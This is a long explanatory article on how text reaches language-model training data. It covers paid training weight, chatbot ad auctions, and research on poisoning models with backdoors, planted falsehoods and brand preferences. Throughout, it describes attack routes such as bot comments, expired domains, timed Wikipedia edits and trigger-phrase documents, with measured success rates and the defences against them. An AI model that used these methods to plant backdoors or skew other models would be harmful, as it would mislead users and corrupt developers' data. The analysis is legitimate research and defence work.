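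The pricing described so far covers influence over post-training. Pricing repetition and late placement would require the same comparison over pretraining, which takes far longer, and no developer would repeat pretraining to calculate one stove maker's bill. A posted price per copy is crude but seems much more likely.

### Whether the buyer got anything

Brackwater would want proof of delivery, which would probably have to come from data attribution, or tracing a model's output to its training data. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) describes attribution as "still largely unsolved" for language models. Matching strings of words can trace some facts to their sources, but not an influence on style, and probably not a slight preference for one stove. Attribution also requires access to the training data, so in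 practice the seller would be testing its own product.

A buyer needs only access to the chatbot to run a before-and-after test. Suppose, as before, that the purchase raises recommendations of Brackwater's stove from 3 in 100 conversations to 5. By the usual statistical standards, Brackwater would have to ask each model about 1,500 times to have a good chance of detecting the change, which even a small company could afford.

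It is hard to tell whether the paid text caused the change. The new model was also trained on newer web pages, in a different mix, and went through different post-training. A magazine may also have praised the stove in the meantime. A proper test requires a second model, trained without the paid text. The VCG payment requires the same model, so a developer that can't afford to train it can't properly calculate the price or prove the effect.

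It would be cheaper for Brackwater to submit 40 claims about its products and have an independent party choose 20 of them at random for training. If the finished model repeats those 20 much more often than the rest, the developer probably trained on them and the training probably worked. But this tests only whether the model repeats the claims, while Brackwater wants it to recommend the stove. The company would also have to keep the other 20 claims off its website, because a crawler might find them there.

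The contract could promise only that the training data will include the agreed text the agreed number of times, and an auditor would check this in the developer's records. Brackwater would then bear the risk that seven copies change nothing. If it paid for each recommendation instead, the developer would bear that risk and would have a reason to produce recommendations by any available means. The developer might reward the model in post-training for recommending the brand, or slip an instruction into the model's input. Brackwater could end up paying for these methods when it had only wanted extra weight for an honest review.

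### When the model is replaced

A sale of training weight also leaves open how long the buyer's priority lasts. Sun and colleagues assume that each group pays once for one finished language model. If Brackwater paid $12,000 and the developer replaced the model after six months instead of twelve, the price per month would double. The buyer would therefore want a minimum period of service, or a promise to train the next model on the same text. A developer that promised this to many companies would have less freedom to improve its data, because it would have to keep their pages in each new corpus.

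The delay before release is also a problem. Brackwater might pay in spring for priority in a model released the following winter, when it has discontinued the stove and can no longer withdraw the text.

### When paid text makes the model worse

The developer may lose most from the damage to its product. Auction designers have studied this problem for ads in chatbot answers. *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that recommends restaurants in a food court, where each restaurant pays for a level of promotional strength. At a low level, the chatbot names a Thai restaurant as one of two places for spicy food. At a high level, it calls the restaurant the best choice "hands down" and warns users that they will regret skipping it. The restaurant may like this answer, but users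 are less satisfied, so the platform can lose overall by selling more strength.

*Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) adds a reserve price, the minimum a bidder must meet. The method includes the value of unpaid content in the total and admits an ad only if the ad raises that total. A developer could apply the same rule to paid training text and reject a page that would harm the model more than it would benefit the buyer.

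But the rule requires an estimate of the harm, and the effect of one page, like that of one book in Meta's case, is too small to measure. A thousand slightly slanted pages could each pass the test and together make the model give poor shopping advice. So the developer would have to set a limit for the whole category, such as a maximum share of paid text in each topic.

### Selling one answer at a time

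Advertising sold when the user asks a question avoids most of these difficulties. OpenAI tells advertisers that it places ads below ChatGPT's responses and chooses among them with a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". In a plain second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the runner-up's bid. This is the simplest form of the VCG payment, because the winner pays what the slot would have been worth to the runner-up, and it can be calculated from the bids without training a model.

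Ad delivery is easy to record as well. Advertisers can pay for views or for valid clicks, and OpenAI updates its counts of both about every 15 minutes. OpenAI also lets advertisers measure conversions, such as purchases, and expanded its measurement tools in October, according to its *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026).

Advertisers still have trouble judging what ChatGPT ads are worth. *6 Months Into ChatGPT Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reported prices from $3 to $22 a click, with no published benchmarks from OpenAI to explain the gap. *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* (Rijo, 2026) reported that a click on a ChatGPT ad would have to cost about 26 cents to match the return on Google's search ads, and that one account had paid $1.72. An advertiser who sees these figures can lower its bid the same day, but someone who had bought seven copies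 in a training corpus would have no comparable figure and would already have spent the money.

Researchers have also designed auctions for influence over the wording of a model's answers. In *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (2023), advertisers bid on each token as the model writes. Soumalias and colleagues warn that an airline-booking site might win every word of a sentence about the cheapest flights to Hawaii up to "book via", then lose the auction for the next word, which would have been its name. *Ad Auctions for LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) instead auctions whole segments of the answer and uses retrieval to account for each ad's relevance.

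Pricing becomes much easier without retraining, and the clearest example is MOSAIC, Soumalias and colleagues' own auction. It has the same goal as the KL version of Sun and colleagues' model, but works on one reply at a time. The system writes several candidate replies and the advertisers score them. It then picks one at random, favouring replies that score well and that the ordinary model would have been likely to give. With enough candidates, the odds of each reply approach those of the ideally retrained model. In the stove example, the system can work out what would have happened without Brackwater by leaving out Brackwater's scores and recalculating the odds.

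Some designs alter the model or its internal workings, but each sale is still temporary. *LLM-Auction* (2025) fine-tunes a model to give higher bidders more prominence. In one example, a ginseng seller bid 41 and a tea seller bid 1. The bids had almost no effect on the original model's output, while the fine-tuned model featured the higher bidder more favourably. The training teaches the model to respond to bids in general, so a company that stops bidding should lose its advantage at the next question. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) sells control over some of the artificial neurons associated with a brand, at prices that discourage heavy interference. So far the method has been worked out only for single replies, not for longer conversations. Sales last longer in Liu, Wang and colleagues' food court, where the platform fixes the restaurants' strength levels for an hour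 or a day before setting them again.

*The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) uses the term "Probability Placement" for an undisclosed commercial policy that changes what a seemingly neutral assistant is likely to say. A platform with such a policy could easily meter this influence and bill for every altered answer without telling the user.

A paid preference in the model's weights would reach all ChatGPT users, including those on the Plus, Pro and Business plans, who see no ads. But a developer with a working ad auction has little reason to sell a one-off influence that it can't measure and that might damage its product. A company that releases its model's weights for others to run is probably more tempted. It doesn't control the screen where the answers appear and can't auction space beside them, so influence over training may be the only advertising it can sell.

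## Whether published text reaches the training set

Someone who doesn't pay a developer has to get text into a training corpus the ordinary way, by putting it on the web and hoping that a crawler collects it and the filters keep it. Graf and colleagues estimated how often this would work for comments that strangers leave on other people's pages. Their analysis, called HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

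$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page has comments}) \times P(\text{comment extracted}) \times P(\text{page passes filters})$$

Each probability applies only to pages that passed the earlier steps. The team took copies of pages that Common Crawl had saved in December 2025, replaced the real comments with planted ones, and ran the results through the public filters used for Olmo 3. It did not post anything on live sites.

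### The odds for a planted comment

1. **Comments on the page.** Of 181,857 pages, 3.4 percent had comments.
2. **Text extraction.** The planted comments were questions with answers, about 37 words in all. The extraction program kept 71.9 percent of them.
3. **Filtering.** Rules about length, repetition and similar features passed 28.8 percent of the remaining pages. The English-language filters passed 40.4 percent of those, and the quality classifier passed 47.1 percent of what was left. Together that is 5.5 percent.

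Multiplying the figures for the separate stages gives about 0.13 percent, or one crawled page in 750. The paper's introduction gives 0.15 percent, which is higher than those figures support.

The planted comments seem to have had little effect on whether pages passed the filters. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2 percent of the time, which the team did not consider significantly different from the rate for pages with planted comments. The filters assess each page as a whole, so they usually keep or remove a short comment along with the article above it.

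The 0.13 percent chance applies to a page picked at random; for a page that already has comments, the chance is about 4 percent. If Brackwater's bot posted invented test results under ten thousand such articles, about 400 of the comments would reach the corpus. That is more than the 250 documents in the trigger-phrase experiment that supporters of poisoning often cite, but 400 short comments total only about 20,000 tokens in a training mix of nearly 6 trillion.

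Graf and colleagues compare their result with Wikipedia. Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks supply 6.67 million of the 9.97 billion documents in Olmo 3's pool, or 0.067 percent. Just 0.13 percent of Common Crawl's pages would outnumber the documents from both sites.

This shows how large the opening is, but no real campaign would use all of it. Common Crawl's snapshots in the Olmo data average 2.4 billion documents each, so commenting on 3.4 percent of one snapshot would take about 80 million comments. Many sites would also reject them. In a larger sample of 372,883 pages with comments, only 84,429 accepted posts from people without an account. Counting only pages that allow this lowers the estimate from 0.13 percent to about 0.03 percent, and some of those sites probably block bots in ways that a saved page doesn't show.

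The two percentages also have different denominators. The 0.13 percent is a share of the pages crawled, while Wikipedia's 0.067 percent is a share of the documents left after cleaning. Cleaning removes most of the crawl, so the planted comments would make up a larger share of what remained. But each comment adds about 50 tokens to a page that someone else wrote, while the average Wikipedia document in the pool has about 550 tokens.

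### Earlier attacks on known sources

Wikipedia is a natural comparison because earlier poisoning research targeted it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) noted in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that hundreds of papers had assumed an attacker could change a training set. They asked whether anyone could, and found two ways to do it.

The first affected large collections of images. Their makers often publish a list of links instead of the pictures, which each user downloads later. By then some of the web domains have expired, and whoever buys them can serve different pictures. For $60, the team could have controlled 0.01 percent of the pictures in either of two popular collections. It bought a few expired domains to see whether anyone still used the links, served no pictures from them, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have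 poisoned. The team looked for signs that someone had already done this but found none, and the most suspicious domain belonged to a speculator showing advertisements.

The second way was to edit Wikipedia shortly before it saved one of its regular snapshots. Editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but a false sentence present when the snapshot is taken stays in that copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, but estimated from past records that well-timed changes could have entered the snapshot for 6.5 percent of English articles. The share was higher for most of the other languages they studied. They doubted that anyone could reach these figures in practice, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans vandals.

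Some of these gaps have since narrowed. Six of the image collections now publish cryptographic hashes, fingerprints that show whether a file has changed. Checking hashes also rejects many harmless pictures, because websites often resize or recompress them. In one collection, 2.9 million pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Three newer collections were released without hashes. The team also warned Wikipedia and suggested that it save articles in random order or hold back each snapshot while editors check it.

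Neither weakness matters much for Olmo 3's text. Common Crawl stores the text of each page, so someone who bought Brackwater's expired domain could affect future snapshots but not old ones. Ettinger and colleagues used a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, so later vandalism or corrections can't change it.

Carlini and colleagues saw no comparable fix for Common Crawl, which has no trusted original to check pages against and no editors to undo bad changes. One idea was to trust a claim only if many websites carry it. They recognized that an attacker could respond by poisoning more sites, which a bot does when it comments under ten thousand articles.

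### Banners and sponsored articles

Common Crawl's copies of web pages leave out automatically placed banners, so these banners are not a useful way to influence training. Graf and colleagues found no text ads among more than a million ad units on 330,567 saved pages, and about 93 percent of the units were empty containers.

Some crawlers run the scripts that load ads, so the team reopened 10,000 pages in an automated browser. Most of the containers now held ads, but three-quarters of the ad units were frames loaded from other websites, whose contents a browser keeps separate from the page's own text. Another 5.6 percent contained readable text, none of it written by advertisers. Most of this text was Google's automatic suggestions of related topics, and the rest was stray code.

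The analysis left out sponsored articles and other ads that look like editorial content. Publishers approve these individually, so they are hard to place on a very large scale, but Brackwater doesn't need that scale. If it paid a camping magazine to run a friendly article about its stove, the text would be part of the page, and nothing obvious would make the filters treat it differently from the magazine's own reviews. The text extractor might even drop the "sponsored" label if the label sat in a separate box. Brackwater could get paid text into a training corpus this way without a deal with the developer.

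### Which messages survive rewriting

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To test how this affects planted text, Graf and colleagues took pages that had passed every filter and had GPT-4o mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. They used 257 to 310 pages for each kind of message.

Rewriting removed nearly all the nonsense. Strings of random characters survived on 1.2 percent of pages, and questions repeated word for word survived on 1.0 percent. Rewriting also broke most backdoors, which are behaviors a model learns to show only after a chosen trigger phrase. On pages that paired a trigger with a harmful answer, the answer survived 70 percent of the time, but the trigger survived only 6.7 percent of the time.

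Claims that one company or product is better than another survived on 65.3 percent of pages. This is to be expected, because a paraphrase is supposed to keep the meaning and improve the wording. GPT-4o mini had no instruction to check whether the claims were true.

Rewriting therefore hinders protesters who rely on gibberish much more than it hinders companies promoting a product. To influence a developer that rewrites its data, a protester would have to plant believable falsehoods, which are also the kind most likely to mislead ordinary readers.

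### What happens to protest text

In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the output of real protest tools, including the tarpit Nepenthes and the bug-filled pages of Poison Fountain. They rebuilt FineWeb, C4 and DCLM, three public pipelines that turn Common Crawl into training text. The table gives the percentage of documents each pipeline kept.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
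|---|---|---|---|
| Nepenthes babble, modelled on web pages | 6.7 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0 | 50.8 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary crawled pages | 8.7 | 15.3 | 0.2 |

Poison Fountain's text passed the filters more often than ordinary pages did in two of the three pipelines, partly because its text is in English and only 28 percent of the ordinary pages were. Human reviewers found errors in about 70 percent of a sample of its text, but the filters didn't remove any of it for being wrong. Most of the text the filters rejected broke a rule that most words must contain a letter. Genuine technical manuals, which are also full of symbols and numbers, broke that rule even more often.

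An even larger share of Poison Fountain's computer code passed filtering. StarCoder2, a public pipeline for preparing code as training data, kept 93.6 percent of it, compared with 95.0 percent of ordinary code. About two-thirds of the sampled Poison Fountain code had defects, both before and after filtering. But StarCoder2 takes its code from public repositories, while Poison Fountain serves its code on web pages, so the high pass rate matters only if someone uploads the code to a repository. Zhang and colleagues note that another tool already does this automatically.

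Some protest text has reached Common Crawl and the FineWeb training set. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 different documents from three traps whose addresses people had shared on Reddit. Only 14 came from Poison Fountain, and the tools' developers ran all three traps. Zhang and colleagues also searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb's published training data and found one page from Nepenthes. It included the words "was largely outside of the population of Las Vegas", and a language filter had rated it 98.5 percent likely to be English.

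That page proves that a tarpit's output can reach a training corpus, but it is one useless page among hundreds of millions. So far, low volume seems to limit the protesters as much as filtering does, because few traps are running and Common Crawl visits them only occasionally.

### A publisher's own page

Brackwater doesn't need a comment form to publish a review on its own website, so the calculation can leave out the 3.4 percent. The review is also the main content of the page, so text extraction is less of a risk, but the filters still apply.

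Graf and colleagues measured pass rates of 28.8 percent for the general rules and 47.1 percent for the quality classifier. At those rates, an English page would have roughly a 14 percent chance of passing both. The rates come from pages with comments in many languages, so the true figure could be quite different.

Publishers also have more control than commenters. Brackwater can choose the length and wording of the whole page and keep it online for years while crawlers return, and no moderator will delete it. But it gets only one document for each page it writes. To get its claims onto thousands of pages, it has to write the pages itself, pay other sites or persuade people to talk about its stoves.

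Governments already publish on that scale. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, documented state-coordinated media in open training corpora. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media's share of the web text used for language models reached 17.8 percent for Uyghur. This is stronger evidence than a simulation because the text was found in real data. It also supports a warning from Graf and colleagues that planted text could more easily make up a large share of the data in languages with little online writing. A government that runs many of the news sites in such a language doesn't need to evade filters to get its text into the data.

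### Other developers' pipelines

The 0.13 percent comes from one public pipeline, and even small technical choices could change it. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) processed the same crawl with three text extractors and then applied identical filters. Of the pages that survived filtering with at least one extractor, only 39 percent survived with more than one. One of the three, trafilatura, is designed to keep comments, and another, jusText, looks mainly for full sentences. A developer that switched between these free programs might keep many more or many fewer planted comments.

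Filters vary even more, as the range from 0.1 to 50.8 percent for Poison Fountain's text shows. The leading AI companies keep their pipelines private, so the estimate could be much too high or much too low for the models behind ChatGPT or Claude. A safer conclusion is that filters judging a page's form will miss a fluent false claim on an otherwise decent page. The tests of all four public pipelines support this, and no leading company has published evidence that its filters do better.

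### How developers and site owners could respond

Graf and colleagues suggest that developers treat comments separately from the article above them, either removing all comments or giving them their own filters. Removing them all would be simple but would also discard useful discussion. Ettinger and colleagues valued some Reddit threads enough to make questions from them, and these questions filled 5.9 percent of Olmo 3's midtraining data.

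Filtering within a page is a possible compromise. Most pipelines keep or reject whole documents, but *FLUX* (2026) describes one that removes bad lines where possible and keeps the rest. This could remove obvious spam without losing the article. It could also keep a messy page that other pipelines would reject, along with any well-written planted comment on it.

Developers could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, or compare snapshots of a page and flag comments that appeared since the last crawl. Honest comments appear between crawls too, so developers could use the flags only to decide where to look more closely.

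Website owners can require accounts, limit how quickly people post, and use moderation tools that catch repetitive comments. Graf and colleagues found that 85 percent of pages with comments used the publishing software WordPress, so stricter default settings in WordPress would protect many websites at once.

These measures would do nothing about false claims on a publisher's own site. For those, Zhang and colleagues recommend testing whether code works and whether factual claims are true. They also suggest using protesters' public posts to find and block known traps. But checking content is difficult to automate. When six language models checked Poison Fountain's output for errors, their agreement with human reviewers ranged from poor to moderate, while the reviewers agreed almost perfectly with one another.

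Code is easier to check because a developer can run it. To check the claim that Brackwater's stove boils water faster than its rivals in a strong wind, someone would have to buy the stoves and test them in those conditions.

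## How far included text shifts a model

A wrong boiling time that gets past a developer's filters may still not change what a chatbot says about stoves. Several teams have planted text in training data and measured the effect. The amount of text needed depends heavily on what it is meant to do.

Planted text can install a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase. It can also teach a fact or an association, such as that Brackwater makes stoves or that its stove weighs 90 grams. Or it can change a preference, so that a model that knew both Brackwater and a rival, and might have recommended either, now favours Brackwater. The often-quoted figure of 250 documents comes from an experiment on backdoors, so it is weak evidence of how many documents it takes to change a preference.

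### A backdoor from 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The largest was trained on 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into each model's training data. Each document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

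They measured the result with perplexity, which expresses how unpredictable a text of $T$ tokens is to a model:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, about as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. The team counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 planted documents, it rose by more than 200 in models of every size, but the attack failed with 100 documents.

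Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 percent of the training data for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016 percent for one with 13 billion. The attack worked just as well on the larger model, even though the planted share was about a twentieth as large.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German after three Latin-sounding words. They found it again when they fine-tuned a finished chatbot to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many planted examples they needed. Anthropic, which took part in the research, limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors".

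A simplified calculation shows why the result doesn't carry over to opinions. Suppose that in the training data a phrase leads to the planted continuation $a$ times and to something else $b$ times. A model that fitted its data perfectly would give the planted continuation a probability of

$$\frac{a}{a+b}$$

A made-up trigger phrase appears nowhere else on the web, so $b$ is zero and the planted answer has probability 1 however large the corpus grows, as long as the model sees enough examples to learn the pattern. A phrase such as "the best small camping stove is" appears on many other pages. With 250 planted pages and 250 ordinary ones, the planted answer gets half the probability, but its share falls to 1 percent if there are 25,000 ordinary pages. This calculation is only a rough guide, because real models generalize between similar phrases instead of keeping separate counts.

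A backdoor is therefore of little use to a brand. Campers would have to type the trigger, and if Brackwater chose a phrase that campers already type, its pages would again be competing with everyone else's. A backdoor could be more useful to a protester, who could put the trigger on web pages once a model had learned it. A chatbot that retrieved one of those pages would then be unable to write anything sensible about it. One person could publish 250 documents of this length. But the planted text in this experiment was mostly random tokens, and a developer that rewrites the web pages it trains on would remove almost all of them.

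### Planted falsehoods

That use of a trigger as copyright protection comes from *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). In that paper, Zhang, Rando and colleagues ran the first experiments to follow planted text from pretraining to a finished chatbot. They trained models of five sizes, up to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, then applied supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization.

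Besides backdoors, the planted text contained 50 product preferences and 50 false facts that needed no trigger, such as that HP printers were better than Epson's and that Mont Blanc was taller than Everest. The finished models favoured the planted answers more often than unpoisoned models did, for both products and facts. One response from the largest model described Texas as slightly smaller than California and included fabricated areas for both states.

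Planted text made up 0.1 percent of the training data, which is a large amount. It came to 100 million tokens, or about a million for each preference or fact if they had equal shares. The team had written only 40 training questions for each, so the models must have seen the same short dialogues hundreds of times. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 0.1 percent would be 15 billion tokens, the equivalent of 12.5 million copies of Brackwater's review. Zhang, Rando and colleagues tried smaller amounts only with the gibberish backdoor, which still worked at 0.001 percent, so a stove maker can't assume that a preference would also work at that level.

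Alber and colleagues (2025) tested false facts at that lower rate in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. They replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation from 2,000 AI-written articles. The model then produced 4.8 percent more harmful content, according to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, its scores on standard language benchmarks didn't change, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the increase in harmful content.

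This is better evidence than any backdoor for the claim that a small amount of planted text can affect a model's output on a familiar subject, because the web has plenty of accurate text about vaccines. But the effect was modest and took 2,000 articles. A campaign could easily produce that many. Alber and colleagues generated 150,000 medical articles within 24 hours, according to Futurism. A single author with one mistaken page has no reason to expect a measurable effect.

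*Layer of Truth* (2025) tested false statements by training already pretrained models on additional text. The models' answers changed in sudden steps. For instance, one model switched from the correct answer, "puck", to "ball". When all the additional text was poisoned, a shift was visible after about 100,000 tokens.

In that experiment, the false statements shifted the model further on common facts than on specialized ones. This is the opposite of what the simple formula suggests, because a fact repeated all over the web should be the hardest to outweigh. But the model was trained on the false statements after the ordinary text, so the result may reflect the order of training more than the balance of evidence. If so, a brand that paid to place its text late in pretraining would have an advantage over a campaign whose pages were scattered through the corpus.

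### Citroen, Boeing and Pfizer

Graf and colleagues measured models' preferences between brands, using much lower rates of planted text than Zhang, Rando and colleagues had used. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on ordinary web text mixed with short planted passages. The passages claimed that Citroen was better than Renault, Boeing better than Airbus, or Pfizer better than Moderna. One said that Citroen cars suit rough roads, and others praised a brand's safety, comfort or cost.

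For each pair, the team wrote 60 questions with answers, planted 40 of them and kept 20 for testing. The test compared the probability the model gave to an answer favouring the planted brand with the probability it gave to the same answer with the names swapped, so the model didn't have to write anything. The score is the percentage of questions on which the answer favouring the planted brand was more probable, and 50 percent means no preference. Models trained without planted text scored between 51 and 57 percent.

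In the largest model, planting text at a rate of 0.001 percent raised the score from 52.5 percent to 63.7 percent. After the team fine-tuned the models on example conversations without planted text, the poisoned model scored 53.6 percent and the clean one 51.3 percent. The table gives the rise, in percentage points, over a clean model of the same size at each of the three poison rates.

| Parameters | Before, 0.001% | Before, 0.01% | Before, 0.1% | After, 0.001% | After, 0.01% | After, 0.1% |
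|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

Before fine-tuning, the effect is clear at every model size and levels off at around 20 points. After fine-tuning, it mostly shrinks as the models get larger. At the highest rate, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of its shift and the largest about 14 percent. The remaining differences between the larger models may be mostly noise. Each score is based on 60 test questions, and the model with 709 million parameters ended up with a smaller shift at the highest rate than at the lowest.

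The 2.3-point shift, if real, doesn't mean two extra recommendations in every hundred conversations, because the test supplies both answers and both names. A camper who asks for a good small stove supplies neither, so the model has to generate the name Brackwater itself. All six companies in the experiment are also famous. A little-known brand first has to become associated with its product, and Graf and colleagues didn't test whether planted text can do that.

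The layout of the passages also mattered. The figures above come from passages written like a chat transcript, which a filter could easily recognize. The team also tried a question-and-answer layout and ordinary prose without labels, both at 0.1 percent. In the largest model, prose raised the score by 18.2 points before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the score was 0.3 points below the clean model's with prose and 2.2 points above it with the question-and-answer layout.

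The layout closest to a normal review left the model with no preference, even at the highest rate, which is discouraging for anyone hoping that a well-written review will make a model prefer their product. Questions and answers did a little better, but when GPT-4o mini paraphrased pages in Graf and colleagues' rewriting test, only 34.3 percent kept both the claim and the layout. A brand that writes in questions and answers may therefore lose the benefit if the developer rewrites its training data.

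### Share or count

A poison rate of 0.001 percent can be a lot of text. The largest model in the brand experiment was trained on about 52 billion tokens, so 0.001 percent was 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,400 planted passages averaging about 50 tokens each. There were only 40 different passages for each pair of brands, so each one appeared about 260 times during training.

In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the same rate would be 150 million tokens, or three million passages. If 0.13 percent of crawled pages carry a planted comment into the corpus, a bot would have to cover about 2.3 billion pages, nearly a whole Common Crawl snapshot, to place that many. If the effect depends on the number of passages rather than their share of the corpus, 10,400 would also be enough in the larger corpus.

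The brand experiment offers a way to compare the two explanations. Some of the smaller models saw about as many planted tokens as larger models did, but as a ten times greater share of their training data. These are the rises before fine-tuning:

| Planted tokens | Smaller model, larger share | Larger model, smaller share |
|---|---|---|
| About 270,000 | 65 million parameters: 9.5 | 709 million parameters: 11.1 |
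| About 560,000 | 150 million parameters: 16.0 | 1.3 billion parameters: 11.2 |
| About 2.7 million | 65 million parameters: 18.6 | 709 million parameters: 17.6 |
| About 5.6 million | 150 million parameters: 20.1 | 1.3 billion parameters: 18.7 |

In three of the four rows, models that saw similar amounts of planted text shifted by similar amounts. But at a constant share of 0.001 percent, the shift grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest, which saw 20 times as many planted tokens. So within this range, the number of planted tokens predicts the shift better than their share does, as it did for the backdoors.

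It would be rash to assume this holds for a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, almost 300 times the size of the largest one here. The experiment used larger models for larger corpora, and Souly and colleagues point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples. That may have offset the dilution in this experiment, but it might not at larger scales.

The planted claims also had little existing preference to overcome. Clean models showed almost no preference between the brands, probably because few web pages compare Citroen's roadside assistance with Renault's. A claim that one famous phone is better than another would compete with a huge number of real opinions, and a larger corpus would contain more of them. The effect may depend more on the planted share of text about the same question than on the planted share of the whole corpus. If so, 10,400 passages about a small camping stove could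 shift a model considerably, while the same number about phones might have no effect.

### 125 edits to Wikipedia

Advocates have already tried to influence models with accurate text. The Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a loose group of volunteers, add sourced material about animal welfare to articles on restaurant chains, supermarkets and politicians. They have made 125 tracked edits to 115 pages. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) reports three tests of how these edits affect language models and concludes that the volunteers have already shaped the leading ones.

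One test used data attribution on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. The method calculates the direction in which training on a text would push the model's weights, then measures how closely that direction matches the one for a question. The test compared 36 edited sections with 36 other sections from the same articles. For questions about animal welfare, edited sections made up 68 percent of the five best matches, against the 50 percent expected by chance. For other questions about the same companies, such as how many stores a supermarket has, they made up 52 percent.

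This is weak evidence that the edits changed Llama, because the method can score any text, whether or not the model trained on it. A section on cage-free eggs should match a question about cage-free eggs more closely than a section on store locations does, whoever wrote it.

Another test estimated what would happen if a text were missing from training. The influence of a document $d$ on a question $q$ is roughly

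$$I(d, q) = L_q(\theta_{-d}) - L_q(\theta)$$

where $L_q$ measures how badly the model predicts the question's text, $\theta$ is the trained model and $\theta_{-d}$ is the same model trained without $d$. Brazilek and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, on 118 edited sections and 118 random passages from Wikipedia. They repeated this with the texts in five different orders. For questions about animal welfare, the ten most influential texts were edited sections every time. For general questions, four to six of the ten were, which is what chance would produce.

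Finally, they fine-tuned one copy of the smaller model on the edited sections and another on the random passages. On animal-welfare text, the first copy had a perplexity of 8.4, 32 percent lower than the second copy's 12.4. The untouched model scored 11.9, so nearly all of the gap came from the first copy's improvement. The abstract describes the test text as held out, but the methods section mentions no separate test set. The models may have been predicting the same sections they had trained on, in which case some improvement would be almost guaranteed.

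These experiments show that a model learns about animal welfare from text about animal welfare. It is much less clear that it learns anything from these edits that it wouldn't learn from other text on the subject. Only the first test used comparison sections from the same articles, and none used animal-welfare text by other writers. The team acknowledges this, and acknowledges that it measured how well models predict text, not what chatbots tell people. All three researchers have ties to animal-welfare organizations, and one belongs to the group that made the edits.

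Half of the texts in the fine-tuning data were edits, whereas they would be a tiny share of a leading developer's corpus. Brazilek and colleagues argue that the effect should be only two to five times weaker in a leading model, rather than 15 to 30 times, because developers often give Wikipedia extra weight and train on it several times. But their calculation starts from a model pretrained on a trillion tokens, while they measured the effect in fine-tuning on 236 short texts. Not every developer favours Wikipedia, either, since the Olmo team reduced its share.

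Suppose the edited sections average 300 tokens and a model trains on each of them nine times. That would be about 320,000 tokens, or one in every 47 million in a corpus of 15 trillion. The edits would have no measurable effect if what matters is their share of the corpus, but if what matters is the number of tokens, this is close to the amount that moved one of Graf and colleagues' models by 11 points before fine-tuning, though here it would be spread over more than a hundred subjects.

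Brazilek and colleagues also argue that news stories and press releases reinforce the edits by carrying the same information. That probably helps animal welfare, but it makes the volunteers' contribution smaller, because a model could have learned about a broken promise on cage-free eggs without their edits.

In the study, the edits that most often ranked as influential gave details, such as a company's dated commitment to stop using battery cages and the name of the group that criticized its slow progress. Scorecard ratings and brief statements of a politician's position ranked lower. This suggests that Brackwater would do better to publish measured boiling times with dates and test conditions than to write that its stove is excellent. Such a page would also be easier to defend, because the company would be trying to teach a fact rather than plant a preference.

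### A campaign the size of a government's

State media can supply much of the training text on a subject. Waight and colleagues compared Chinese news that the government had scripted or selected with the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, a public training dataset. They found extensive overlap in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64 percent of that part and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share with extensive overlap ranged from 3 to 24 percent, depending on the term. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so other websites had copied much of the text.

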